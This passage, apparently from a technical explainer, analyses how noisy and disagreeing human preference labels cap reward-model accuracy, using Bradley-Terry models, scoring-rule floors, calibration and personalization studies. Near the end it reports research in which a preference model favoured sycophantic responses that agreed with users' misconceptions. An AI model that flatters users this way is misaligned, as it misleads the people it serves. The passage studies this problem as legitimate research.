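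Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, correct for a similar kind of self-agreement. They study how often people and models give the true answer when that answer can't be observed. If one annotator being right never makes another less likely to be right, the average annotator's accuracy is at most the square root of the agreement rate. Their first version of this bound also pairs each annotator with themselves, which counts as perfect agreement. With K annotators, this adds at most 1/K to the square of the bound, so the effect is negligible on large panels. With three annotators sorting film reviews into five levels of sentiment, removing the self-pairings lowered the bound from 79.0 to 66.0 percent.

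Xu and colleagues also treat a model's accuracy on the combined human label as a minimum for its accuracy on the true answer. This requires that when the combined label is wrong, the model is more likely to be right than to make the same mistake. A model that has learned the annotators' shared errors can break that condition, and it may then agree with their votes more often than with the true answer.

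## What changes if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model?

The Bradley-Terry model gives each response a score and uses the gap between two scores to predict how labelers will split. If those gaps also follow a normal distribution, an agreement rate of 73 percent implies a single-label ceiling of about 80.5 percent, whereas the agreement rate alone allows anything from 73 to 83.9 percent. Bradley-Terry also makes the probability that a labeler prefers one response a natural target for the reward model. Even a reward model that matched every probability exactly would have a loss above zero on people's labels, because the labels are noisy.

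### From score gaps to the ceiling

Write g for the score gap, r_A − r_B. The share of people who prefer A is 1/(1 + e^−g), and the margin is the difference between the two shares:

d = |1 − e^−g|/(1 + e^−g) = tanh(|g|/2)

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is 0 at a gap of 0 and approaches 1 as the gap grows. A gap of 0.85 gives a margin of 0.4, which is the 70/30 pair. Putting this margin into the earlier formulas gives

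- p = (1 + E[tanh²(g/2)])/2
- single-label ceiling = (1 + E[tanh(|g|/2)])/2

Both now depend on how widely the gaps vary. The Bradley-Terry formula doesn't narrow the ceiling's range by itself, because every margin below 1 corresponds to some gap. At p = 0.73, the ceiling is at the top of its range if every gap is 1.65 points, and almost at the bottom if every gap is either zero or very large. Calculating a single value for the ceiling requires a further assumption about how the gaps are distributed.

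The usual choice is a normal distribution centered on zero. Its standard deviation then determines everything else:

| Standard deviation of the gaps | Agreement rate p | Single-label ceiling | Range allowed by p alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.7% | 67.5% | 58.7–70.8% |
| 2 | 69.7% | 77.8% | 69.7–81.4% |
| 2.4 | 73.0% | 80.5% | 73.0–83.9% |
| 3 | 77.0% | 83.6% | 77.0–86.8% |
| 4 | 81.8% | 87.1% | 81.8–89.8% |

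The table shows the accuracy ceiling for a given agreement rate p. The InstructGPT labelers' measured rate of 72.6 percent corresponds to a ceiling of about 80 percent.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, work through a similar example. They draw two responses from one language model, assume normal scores, and calculate how often a labeler picks the response with the higher score. That is the single-label ceiling under another name. Their figures of 67.5, 72.5, 77.8 and 84.3 percent match gaps with standard deviations of 1, 1.41, 2 and 3.16. (The density they print for the example implies gaps 1.41 times as wide, which would make the first figure 72.5 percent.)

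The Bradley-Terry model gives each response a fixed true score. The split among labelers follows its formula if each labeler adds a personal bias to each response's score and picks the response with the higher total, and the difference between a labeler's two biases follows a standard logistic distribution across labelers. The randomness then comes entirely from who happens to label the pair, as it does in a labeler pool.

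At p = 0.73, the differences in quality between responses have a standard deviation of 2.4. This is about a third larger than the standard deviation of the differences in taste between people, which is 1.81 for a standard logistic distribution.

### How much the assumptions matter

If the difference between biases follows a normal distribution instead of a logistic one, the result is the Thurstone model, an older rival to Bradley-Terry. With normal gaps, it has an exact formula for the ceiling:

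ceiling = 1/2 + arcsin(√(sin(π(p − 1/2))))/π

At p = 0.73 this gives 80.2 percent, compared with 80.5 percent for Bradley-Terry. The choice between the two curves hardly affects the ceiling.

The distribution of gaps matters more, and there is some evidence about it. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) generated 8,192 responses to each of four prompts and scored them all with a large reward model. None of the four sets of scores was quite normal, and all had a longer tail of bad responses than of good ones, most clearly for a creative-writing prompt.

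That kind of lopsidedness matters fairly little here, because the gap between two responses drawn at random is as likely to be positive as negative. A bigger problem is that some prompts produce much more varied responses than others. Suppose the gaps have a standard deviation of 1 on half the pairs and 4 on the other half. Averaging the table's rows for those two values gives p = 70.2 percent and a ceiling of 77.3 percent. Someone who assumed a single normal distribution would calculate a ceiling of 78.2 percent from the same p, about a point too high.

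More extreme mixtures produce larger errors, up to the ends of the range that p allows. So 80.5 percent is a reasonable guess for a dataset with p = 0.73, and researchers can test it with four or more labels per pair.

### Scoring the probabilities

Accuracy depends only on which response the reward model scores higher. To test the model's probabilities against labels, researchers use a proper scoring rule, which Gneiting defines as one whose expected score is best when the forecaster reports the true probabilities. The Brier score and the log loss are both proper.

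Let P be the share of the pool that prefers A, and q the model's probability for A. Code the label y as 1 if the labeler picks A and 0 otherwise. The Brier score on the pair is (q − y)², and its expected value is

P(q − 1)² + (1 − P)q² = (q − P)² + P(1 − P)

The last term doesn't depend on the model. It is the variance of the label, and in terms of the margin it equals (1 − d²)/4. Averaging over pairs and substituting E[d²] = 2p − 1 gives

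average Brier score = E[(q − P)²] + (1 − p)/2

The floor of (1 − p)/2 is the same as in the game between Alice and Bob. In the formula, the amount above the floor is exactly the mean squared error in the model's probabilities. The formula holds whether or not preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model.

At p = 0.73 the floor is 0.135. A reward model that scores 0.18 is 0.045 above the floor, and this difference is the mean squared error of its probabilities. The square root is 0.21, so the probabilities are typically off by about 21 percentage points. A model that always predicts 50 percent scores 0.25, which corresponds to a typical error of 34 points.

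This estimate is sensitive to errors in p. If p comes from about 67 pairs, as in *LegalRewardBench*, its standard error is around 5 points. The floor could then easily be 0.025 higher or lower, and a score of 0.18 could mean a typical error anywhere from 14 to 26 points.

When every test pair has two labels, y₁ and y₂, averaging the product (q − y₁)(q − y₂) over the test set is a more direct way to estimate the mean squared error. The labels are independent once the pair is fixed, so the product has an expected value of exactly (q − P)², and no separate estimate of p is needed.

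(Some papers add the squared errors for both responses. Doing so doubles the score and the floor, which becomes 1 − p.)

### The log loss

The log loss is the training loss defined earlier with the Bradley-Terry model. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Beyond Binary Preferences* as the standard objective for a Bradley-Terry reward model. With natural logarithms, a model that always predicts 50 percent has a loss of 0.693 nats.

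The smallest expected loss on a pair is the entropy of the split,

H = −P ln P − (1 − P) ln(1 − P)

and a model achieves it by setting q = P. To relate the entropy to p, expand it in powers of the margin:

H = ln 2 − d²/2 − d⁴/12 − d⁶/30 − …

The agreement rate gives the average of d² but not of the higher powers, so it can't determine the floor exactly. All the terms after ln 2 are negative, which makes H a concave function of d². The same reasoning that bounded the majority-label ceiling then gives a range. The floor is lowest when every pair is either evenly split or unanimous, and highest when every pair has the same margin:

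2(1 − p) ln 2 ≤ floor ≤ H at a margin of √(2p − 1)

At p = 0.73 the floor lies between 0.374 and 0.441 nats. With normal gaps it is about 0.417.

A reward model with a test loss of 0.45 nats on such data could be 0.009 nats above the floor, with almost nothing left to learn, or 0.076 nats above it. A loss well below 0.374 on the training pairs means the model has memorized individual labels, since no model's expected loss on new labels could be that low.

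The log loss penalizes overconfidence more heavily than the Brier score does. On the 70/30 pair, a model that gives A a probability of 0.99 has an expected log loss of 1.39 nats, compared with a minimum of 0.61, and an expected Brier score of 0.294, compared with a minimum of 0.21. Both scores are worse than the model would get by answering 50 percent, even though it picks the favorite and so has the highest possible accuracy on the pair.

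Training on the probabilities themselves to avoid noisy labels requires knowing how labelers split on each pair, but most datasets have only one label per pair. Some developers instead convert a single labeler's strength of preference into a probability. Afsharrad and colleagues give the example of 0.95 for "significantly better", 0.85 for "better", 0.75 for "slightly better" and 0.65 for "negligibly better". They object that these numbers are arbitrary.

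One person's strong preference also doesn't show that 95 percent of people share it, which is a problem if the aim is to predict how people split. Afsharrad and colleagues propose learning the boundaries between levels of preference strength from data, and their models predict a labeler's rating to within one level about 85 percent of the time. But the models still predict how strongly a labeler will feel, which can differ from how many labelers will agree.

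### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. To check this, Bai and colleagues plotted their preference models' accuracy against the score gap between the two responses and compared it with the curve 1/(1 + e^−gap), which shows how often a calibrated model should be right. A calibrated model should be right 73 percent of the time at a gap of 1, 88 percent at 2 and 95 percent at 3. Models trained only on helpfulness judgments followed the curve very closely. Those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident, meaning they were right more often than their gaps implied.

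Bai and colleagues wanted calibrated scores because they used the scores as rewards when training a language model. If the scores are calibrated, a given rise in reward should correspond to a predictable rise in how often people prefer the output. They limited this claim to responses like those in the training data. On a separate set of comparisons written by people, the largest model was confidently wrong about three examples, each time scoring a polished but misleading answer above one that admitted ignorance.

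They also found that accuracy fell when both responses had high scores. One reason they suggest is that two good responses tend to have similar scores. Under the Bradley-Terry model, similar scores also lower the best possible accuracy. If training a language model makes its responses more alike, so that the standard deviation of the gaps between their scores falls from 2.4 to 1, the best possible accuracy drops from 80.5 to 67.5 percent with no change in the labelers.

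Expected calibration error is a common summary of calibration. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) calculated it by sorting predictions into bins and averaging the differences between each bin's average prediction and its observed frequency, weighted by the number of predictions in the bin. They applied it to reward models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which a model must pick the best of four responses. The better-calibrated models also tended to be more accurate. This correlation was strongest in the categories for safety and staying on topic, and weakest in those for math and following precise instructions.

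A reward model can accurately pick the response most labelers prefer and still mispredict how labelers split. Doubling every score leaves the model's choices and accuracy unchanged, but turns a predicted 70/30 split into 84/16.

### Confidence equals accuracy, not the ceiling

A model's confidence is the larger of q and 1 − q. A calibrated model is right on 80 percent of the pairs where its confidence is 80 percent. The same is true at every other confidence level, so its average confidence over a test set equals its accuracy.

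That average measures how predictable people are given what the model has learned, so it is not necessarily the ceiling. Ushio and colleagues made this point with a model that always predicts 50 percent, and a less extreme model shows the same thing.

Suppose that 90 percent of people prefer the first response on half the pairs, and 30 percent do on the other half. A model that can't tell the two kinds of pair apart predicts a 60 percent preference for the first response every time. It is perfectly calibrated, and its average confidence and accuracy are both 60 percent. The ceiling is 80 percent, the average accuracy of always choosing the response most people prefer, which is right 90 percent of the time on the first half and 70 percent on the second.

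The Brier score shows the difference. In this example, two labelers agree 70 percent of the time, so the lowest possible expected score is 0.15, and the model scores 0.24. The gap of 0.09 is the mean squared error of the model's probabilities, which are off by 30 percentage points on every pair.

There is also a check that uses only the model's probabilities and p. If the model's probabilities were the true splits, two labelers would agree at a rate of

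p_model = E[q² + (1 − q)²]

The agreement rate that a calibrated model predicts, p_model, can't be higher than the observed rate, p. The mean squared error between the model's predicted splits and the true splits is (p − p_model)/2. Here p_model is 0.52 and p is 0.70, so the error is again 0.09. A calibrated model has learned the true splits only if p_model equals p.

### Noisy labels and the true ranking

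People's labels can be useful for learning which responses are better even when the ceiling is low. Aouad and colleagues (2026) show this with simulated labels, for which the true scores are known.

One study used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. It generated 600 responses for each of 1,000 prompts and paired them off, which gave 300,000 comparisons. In one version of the data, the response with the higher score always won. In the other, labels were drawn at random from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, and the lower-scoring response won in 33.6 percent of pairs.

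A model that ranked every response correctly would match only 66.4 percent of the noisy labels. This is the highest accuracy any reward model can be expected to reach on these labels, even though it looks low. If the gaps are roughly normally distributed, two simulated labelers would agree about 58 percent of the time.

Aouad and colleagues then trained much smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They used each model to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses to new prompts, and checked the true scores of the responses it picked. Their theory predicts that the best achievable gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whether or not the labels are noisy. For the smallest reward models, this curve accounted for 99.2 percent of the variation in the gain with noiseless labels and 95.1 percent with noisy ones. For models about three times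 larger, it accounted for 98.9 percent with noiseless labels and 96.3 percent with noisy ones.

So more data helped in much the same way even when a third of the labels were wrong. The noise may still have reduced the gain, because the same type of curve can fit well at a lower level. Aouad and colleagues suspect that noisy labels require more comparisons before the pattern becomes clear.

The proof shows why noisy comparisons can still recover the ranking. It compares every response in a large set with every other response once, then ranks them by the share of comparisons they win. A better response is more likely to win against any given opponent, so its expected share is higher. As the set grows, chance errors in the shares shrink, and the response with the largest share becomes almost as good as the true best.

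Suppose one response is expected to win 60 percent of its comparisons and another 50 percent. After 1,000 comparisons each, the difference between their observed win rates has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. The better response will almost certainly have the higher win rate, even though it loses about 40 percent of its comparisons.

Reward models rarely get data like that. In the experiment, as in most preference datasets, each response appeared in only one comparison. Sun and colleagues contrast this with chatbot arenas, where one study compared 130 language models using 1.7 million votes, or more than 26,000 per model. One comparison per response is too few to estimate a separate score for each. The reward model has to find features that many responses share, such as clarity or correctness, and average out the noise across those responses. Sun and colleagues prove that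 a neural network can recover the true scores this way, up to a constant, if the scores vary smoothly with the features and there is enough data.

All of this assumes Bradley-Terry noise, under which labelers are always more likely to prefer the better response. If most labelers share a mistake, collecting more labels will only make the wrong preference look more certain.

### When no set of scores fits

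The Bradley-Terry model can also be wrong about the splits themselves. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by 70/30. A model that can judge each pair separately picks every favorite and is right 70 percent of the time, which is the ceiling. A reward model gives each response one score, so it has to put the three in order. The best it can do is an order such as A, B, C, which gets two of the favorites right and one wrong, for an expected accuracy of

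(0.7 + 0.7 + 0.3)/3 = 56.7 percent

This accuracy is lower than the 58 percent rate at which two labelers agree. Training lowers it further because the three responses are in symmetrical positions, so the log loss is smallest when they all have the same score. The model then predicts 50 percent for each pair.

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) points out that Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce a set of splits exactly if and only if the log odds of the preferences sum to zero around every cycle. A 70/30 split has log odds of ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. In the example, the sum around the cycle is 2.54, so no scores can reproduce the splits exactly.

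A group can have cyclic preferences even when each person in it is consistent. If a third of the people rank three responses A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. If everyone is consistent, the three majorities can't all exceed two thirds, because a consistent person can hold at most two of these three preferences. For all three majorities to reach 70 percent, at least a tenth of the people must have cyclic preferences themselves, perhaps because they notice different features in different pairs.

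It is unclear how often cyclic preferences occur in real preference data. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) tested reward models on such preferences, but used datasets built for that purpose from an existing collection. It proposes representing each response by several numbers instead of one, which allows a reward model to represent cycles.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested whether language models' choices follow a rule implied by Bradley-Terry. If A beats B and B beats C, A should beat C by at least the larger of the two majorities. The models broke this rule more often than sampling noise could explain, even after controls for the order and labeling of the options. This result matters when AI judges supply the labels, but it isn't evidence about people.

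The loss in accuracy also depends on how many pairs belong to cycles. If 70/30 cycles made up a tenth of a dataset and scores fitted the rest, a reward model's highest possible accuracy would be 1.3 points below the ceiling.

Milder departures from Bradley-Terry don't reduce accuracy. Suppose people prefer A to B and B to C by 70/30, but A to C by 75/25 instead of the 84/16 that Bradley-Terry would imply. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry model predicts about 66/34, 66/34 and 79/21. Each probability is off by about 4 points, but the model still predicts the majority's choice in every pair.

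### Is the right order enough?

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, argue that errors of this kind don't matter for the main use of a reward model, which is to find good responses. If developers generate 100 responses and keep the one with the highest score, any model that ranks the responses correctly will pick the same one, whatever the exact scores are.

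On this view, the Bradley-Terry model is one option among several. Sun and colleagues propose instead training an ordinary classifier to predict whether a response won or lost its comparison, without the other response as input, and using the classifier's output as the score.

They also prove that a model which agrees with nearly all the labels must have nearly the right order, but the theorem applies only if the model matches more than 85 percent of labels. When p is 73 percent, no model can be expected to match that many, because the ceiling is at most 83.9 percent. The ceiling can reach 85 percent only if p is at least 74.5 percent. For typical preference data, the proof by Aouad and colleagues is more useful because it allows for heavy noise.

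The argument is strongest when developers pick the best of several responses. But reinforcement learning usually maximizes the average score, which depends on the gaps between scores as well as their order. Suppose one language model's responses always score 2, while another's score 0 or 3 with equal probability. The averages are 2 and 1.5, so training favors the first model. Squaring the scores keeps the responses in the same order but changes the averages to 4 and 4.5, so training now favors the second.

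Calibration doesn't determine which scale to use for the reward. Bai and colleagues used the preference model's score directly as the reward, as earlier researchers had, but wrote that there was no good reason to do so. They thought it might be better to penalize bad responses more heavily than the scores did.

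## Does it matter why labelers agree or disagree?

What a model can achieve depends on why people disagree, which the agreement rate p does not measure. If people change their own answers from one day to the next, no model can predict every answer. If they have fixed but different tastes, a model that knows who is judging could in principle predict every answer. People can also agree because they share a mistake, in which case the model with the highest score makes the same mistake. A dataset with p = 0.73 could contain any mixture of these cases. Telling them apart takes other data, such as repeated answers from the same person, labelers' identities or independently checked facts.

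### When people change their answers

For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. In each pair, one answer drew on stored personal details and the other didn't. Ten of them returned three days later and judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same answer as before in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68 percent.

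The single-label bound also works for one person's repeated answers. The answers that a person might give on different days take the place of the labeler pool, and the retest rate takes the place of p:

0.68 ≤ ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2 × 0.68 − 1))/2 = 0.80

So even a model with complete information about these people's tastes could predict only 68 to 80 percent of their choices on average. The figure is 80 percent if everyone leans 80/20 on every pair, and 68 percent if people are certain about 36 percent of pairs and choose at random on the rest.

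With 75 comparisons, the retest rate has a standard error of 5.4 points. A rate one standard error lower or higher would put the top of the range at 75 or 84 percent. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because only ten people supplied the data and some may be more consistent than others. Participants who remembered their first choice may have repeated it, which would make them seem more consistent than they are. But the scale included a tie, and moving from a preference to a tie counts as a change.

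People repeated 34 of 46 strong preferences (73.9 percent) and 17 of 29 slight ones (58.6 percent). That is the expected direction, but the 15-point difference has a standard error of about 11 points. The study's reward model was 72.8 percent accurate on strong preferences, and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* describes this as approaching the 73.9 percent retest rate. But a retest rate is no more a cap on accuracy than p is. The ceiling on strong preferences is at least 73.9 percent and could be around 85 percent. (The upper figure is approximate, because only the first answer determined which preferences counted as strong.)

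With both a retest rate, s, and an agreement rate, p, one can work out how much disagreement comes from inconsistency. Suppose a person picks A with probability a, and call 2a − 1 that person's lean. By the same algebra as for p,

s = (1 + E[lean²])/2

For two different people, the product of their leans replaces the square. Averaged over people, that product is d². Subtracting the two formulas gives

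s − p = half the average variance of leans between people

This can't be negative, so on average people agree with themselves at least as often as with each other. The disagreement rate then splits into two parts:

1 − p = (1 − s) + (s − p)

Disagreement between labelers has two parts, inconsistency and stable difference. If two labelers agree with each other at a rate p of 0.73, and a labeler gives the same answer twice at a rate s of 0.85, then 15 of the 27 points of disagreement come from people changing their answers and 12 from lasting differences between them. We can't calculate this breakdown from the memory study because each participant judged pairs that nobody else saw.

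### When people have different tastes

Suppose a pool of labelers contains two groups of equal size that hold fixed, opposite views on 54 percent of pairs and agree on the other 46 percent. Two labelers drawn at random agree with probability 0.46 + 0.54 × 0.5 = 0.73. A model with no information about the labeler can do no better than chance on the divided pairs, so its accuracy can't exceed 73 percent. Its accuracy could reach 100 percent if it were also given the labeler's group.

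The table compares this dataset with three others that have the same p:

| Dataset with p = 0.73 | Retest rate | Ceiling, labeler unknown | Ceiling, labeler known |
|---|---|---|---|
| People toss a coin on 54% of pairs and all agree on the rest | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Two groups hold fixed, opposite views on 54% of pairs and agree on the rest | 100% | 73% | 100% |
| Each person picks the favorite 84% of the time on every pair | 73% | 83.9% | 83.9% |
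| Every pair splits 84/16, and nobody ever changes their answer | 100% | 83.9% | 100% |

The last column assumes the model has learned each person's tastes. With two groups this is easy, since one earlier label on a pair the groups disagree about reveals which group a person belongs to. But people could have fixed opinions that follow no pattern. They would give the same answers if asked again, but their past labels wouldn't help a model predict their answer on a new pair.

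### Separating stable opinions from noise

Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, use repeated answers to estimate what people would say without the noise. They define a person's primary label as the one that person would give most often if they labeled an item many times without remembering earlier answers. If people depart from their primary label with probability f, two answers from the same person differ with probability

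r = 2f(1 − f), which gives f = (1 − √(1 − 2r))/2

In the memory study r is 0.32, so f is 0.20. This matches the 80 percent at the top of the range, because both calculations assume every answer is equally noisy. If some pairs are harder than others, f could be as high as 0.32. Gordon and colleagues reduce this problem by estimating f separately for items with similar levels of disagreement.

The next step corrects the vote. If a share P* of people have A as their primary label, the share who pick A on a given day is P = P*(1 − f) + (1 − P*)f. Solving for P* gives

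P* = (P − f)/(1 − 2f)

Gordon and colleagues use as an example a comment from Jigsaw, a collection of 1.8 million online comments that people labeled as toxic or not. Six of ten annotators called the comment toxic. When people labeled a comment with a similar level of disagreement twice, they changed their answer 29.1 percent of the time, so f is 0.176. The formula turns the 60/40 vote into a 65/35 split of stable opinions.

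They applied the method to five datasets. For four of them, this table shows the share of labels that match the majority's choice before and after the correction:

| Task | Labels as given | Estimated primary labels |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether articles are credible | 49.1% | 62.6% |
| Rating adult content on web pages | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| Recognizing objects in small images | 90.1% | 91.1% |
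| Identifying a word's meaning in context | 98.7% | 99.7% |

By this estimate, inconsistency explains much of the disagreement about credible articles and almost none of the disagreement about adult content. The adult-content figure is more trustworthy because it uses repeat labels from the same people. The credibility dataset had no repeat labels, so Gordon and colleagues estimated f from how well a statistical model could reproduce each person's labels using patterns among annotators. On the adult-content data, this method gave an average f of 0.226, compared with 0.054 from the repeat labels. The 62.6 percent figure for credibility may therefore be too high.

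Another check of the method used Jigsaw comments that the same person had labeled at least three times, with that person's most common answer as the primary label. The correction closed about 27 percent of the gap between the uncorrected measured accuracy and the accuracy based on those answers.

The metric for the fifth dataset, the full Jigsaw collection, was ROC AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. A classifier that scored 0.973 against majority labels scored only 0.726 against individuals' estimated primary labels. Removing noise from individuals' labels did little to close the gap between the two scores.

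### What people disagree about

Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement in two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They read samples of disputed pairs and assigned one or more causes to each:

| Possible cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the response | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
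| Factual or other errors | 14% | 24% |

Two responses to a prompt about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift were 356 and 53 words long. A labeler could prefer either response without making a mistake. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than labeling errors.

The study is good evidence that careless errors aren't the main cause of disagreement. It is weaker evidence that labelers' preferences are stable, because the researchers inferred the causes from the responses and didn't ask anyone to judge a pair twice. A labeler who picks the long answer today might pick the short one next week, and the disagreement would still look like one about length.

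### Experts and crowdworkers

Two experts and two crowdworkers labeled each MultiPref item. On items where each group was unanimous, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2 percent of the time. When Jha counted ties as a third answer, their labels differed 23.6 percent of the time. In MT-Bench, a smaller dataset, the benchmark's authors and recruited experts chose opposite winners on 8.5 percent of the 246 items where each group was unanimous.

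These figures don't by themselves show that the groups have different tastes. Suppose all four labelers came from one pool that splits 82/18 on every pair of responses. Both groups would be internally unanimous on (0.82² + 0.18²)² ≈ 50 percent of pairs. They would unanimously choose opposite winners on 2 × 0.82² × 0.18² ≈ 4.4 percent of all pairs, or about 9 percent of those where both groups are unanimous. To test for a real difference, one could randomly reassign which of the four labels count as expert and check whether such reversals become rarer.

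Jha also compared three language models with both groups. All three agreed more often with the crowd's majority than with the experts', by 3.7 to 6.9 points. This gap could reflect different tastes, or noisier labels from the experts, since the two experts on a pair disagreed half the time. Jha at first favored noise. If noise were the cause, the most consistent language model should have shown the largest gap, but it showed the smallest, so Jha withdrew the explanation and left the cause open.

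Whatever the reason labelers agree or disagree, the choice of labelers affects a model's score on individual pairs, as it did for InstructGPT's held-out labelers. It may affect averages less. Six language models ranked in the same order under expert and crowd labels. But Jha estimates that switching labeler groups would change the order of six models 28 percent of the time and of ten models 86 percent of the time.

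### Reward models for individual people

If people have stable tastes, a separate reward model for each person could beat the ceiling for a randomly drawn labeler. The difficulty is that most people supply few labels. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes one solution, in which everyone shares a small set of K scoring functions and each person has their own weights:

r_n = w_n1 V₁ + w_n2 V₂ + … + w_nK V_K

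Each person's weights are never negative and add up to 1. If V₁ rewarded detail and V₂ rewarded brevity, someone with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would usually prefer the longer answer. Training fits the shared functions and everyone's weights at the same time, using the same Bradley-Terry loss as an ordinary reward model. Two functions would be enough for the two-group dataset.

*PEBS* (2026) addresses the related problem that a model fitted to everyone's ratings describes an average rater who may not match any actual person. It uses partial pooling, which gives each rater an individual adjustment but pulls that adjustment toward the group's average when there is little data about the rater.

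*TIGER* (2026) provides some evidence that individual tastes are learnable. Two PhD researchers each rated 2,000 research ideas, and three language models also acted as raters. The study then trained one reward model per rater. For all five raters, the model trained on a rater's own ratings predicted that rater better than the other four models did. With only two humans, the study shows that people's tastes can differ in learnable ways, but not how common such differences are.

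The gain is small when a model has seen only a few examples. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), language models predicted individual annotators' judgments after seeing between one and eight of their earlier ones. For judgments of harmlessness, one example from the right person gave no advantage, and eight gave an advantage of about 4 points. Overall accuracy was 53 percent on helpfulness and 49 percent on harmlessness, slightly below the 50 percent achieved by always guessing each annotator's most common harmlessness label.

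Naming the majority label of the three annotators on each item scored much higher, at 77 to 80 percent, but each annotator's own vote counted toward that majority. If three people chose at random among three labels, this method would still score 5/7, or 71 percent, on the items with a majority. The high score therefore doesn't show that individual taste hardly matters, and it is a poor measure of how well a model could predict a person from other people's opinions.

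*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models on comparisons where knowing the user should matter a great deal. A language model wrote one response to satisfy a particular user's criteria and another to avoid them. Human evaluators who had the criteria rated how well each response met them, giving the first kind 4.8 to 4.9 out of 5 and the second about 1.5. Reward models without the criteria chose the response written to satisfy them at most 75.9 percent of the time.

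That is still well above chance, which Ma and colleagues attribute to overlap between personal criteria and qualities that most people like. The evaluators also rated the intended responses somewhat higher for general helpfulness. Adding a user's history to a standard reward model's input made the model worse, because its training had included nothing similar. Five reward models trained on preference data for this test, most of them designed for personalization, scored between 49 and 68 percent. The dataset has only one question per user, which handicaps methods meant to learn from several. So identifying the labeler raises the accuracy a reward model could reach, but current models often can't use the information.

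### Reward models that predict disagreement

Another approach predicts how much people will disagree, without identifying the labeler. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models to give each response a mean and a variance instead of a single score. On MultiPref, their model was about as accurate as an ordinary Bradley-Terry model (66.4 percent compared with 66.3 percent), but it was better at flagging disputed pairs, with an AUC of 0.615 compared with 0.458. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

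Accuracy depends only on whether a reward model picks the preferred response, so the benefit of identifying disputed pairs comes when developers use the model. They could ask for more labels on a disputed pair, or avoid training a language model to strongly favor one response. Ordinary reward models gave disputed pairs score gaps similar to those for pairs on which people agreed, even when they had trained on every individual label.

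Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out a limit on what such models can learn from comparisons. They suppose that people's opinions of each response follow a normal distribution with mean r and standard deviation s, so that

P(a person prefers A to B) = Φ((r_A − r_B)/√(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all these probabilities unchanged, so no number of comparisons can reveal the true scale of the disagreement.

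Fang and colleagues prove that two extra yes-or-no labels per response solve the problem. Each label records whether the response is above a fixed quality threshold. Suppose 84 percent of people would place a response above a threshold of 0 and half would place it above a threshold of 1. The mean is then 1. In a normal distribution, 84 percent of values lie above the point one standard deviation below the mean, so that point is 0 and the standard deviation is also 1. In their experiments, other reward models or language models supplied the threshold labels, so the scale depended partly on those models and not only on people.

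A predicted variance doesn't show why labelers disagree. If each person labels a pair once, a 50/50 split looks the same whether two groups hold firm views or everyone is guessing.

### When people share a mistake

So far the favorite has been the right answer by definition. That is reasonable for questions of taste, but in some pairs one response is objectively better, for instance because the other contains a false claim, and the majority can prefer the worse one.

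Suppose every pair splits 84/16 and the majority is wrong on 10 percent of pairs. A model that always picks the truly better response matches a random labeler with probability

0.9 × 0.839 + 0.1 × 0.161 = 0.771

A model that always copies the majority scores 83.9 percent, even though it is wrong a tenth of the time. A model that is always right scores almost 7 points lower. Scoring both against a large panel's majority vote would widen the gap, with the correct model at about 90 percent and the copying model at 100. The agreement rate doesn't reveal this problem, because it is 73 percent whether the majority is right or wrong. A retest wouldn't reveal it either, since people can repeat a mistake consistently.

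The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a preference for fluent wrong answers as a common error in preference data. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested for this kind of error in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. Sycophancy here means seeking people's approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with their false beliefs. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. Five crowdworkers then compared a response that corrected the user with a persuasive one that agreed.

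The workers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably on harder misconceptions. They couldn't look anything up, and none of them was the user in the conversation, so flattery alone doesn't explain their choices. The preference model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 assistant made similar errors. It preferred the sycophantic response over a detailed correction 45 percent of the time on the hardest misconceptions. It preferred the sycophantic response over a short correction with no explanation on 95 percent of all the misconceptions.

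The test was deliberately difficult. Each sycophantic response was the best of 4,096 attempts, as scored by another preference model, so the results don't show how often majorities are wrong in ordinary data. But ordinary data does show a sign of the same tendency. Sharma and colleagues analyzed 15,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and found that, of 23 features, agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which response people chose. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen.

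One suggested remedy is to collect more votes per pair, but this helps only where most people prefer the truthful response. Fact-checking and expert labels can help with the other pairs.

### Accuracy against the truth

The square-root limit that Xu and colleagues place on people's accuracy against the truth follows from the fact that two labelers who are both right must agree. If each is right with probability t, and one being right never makes another less likely to be right, then

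p ≥ P(both right) ≥ t²

so t is at most √p. At p = 0.73 the limit is 85.4 percent.

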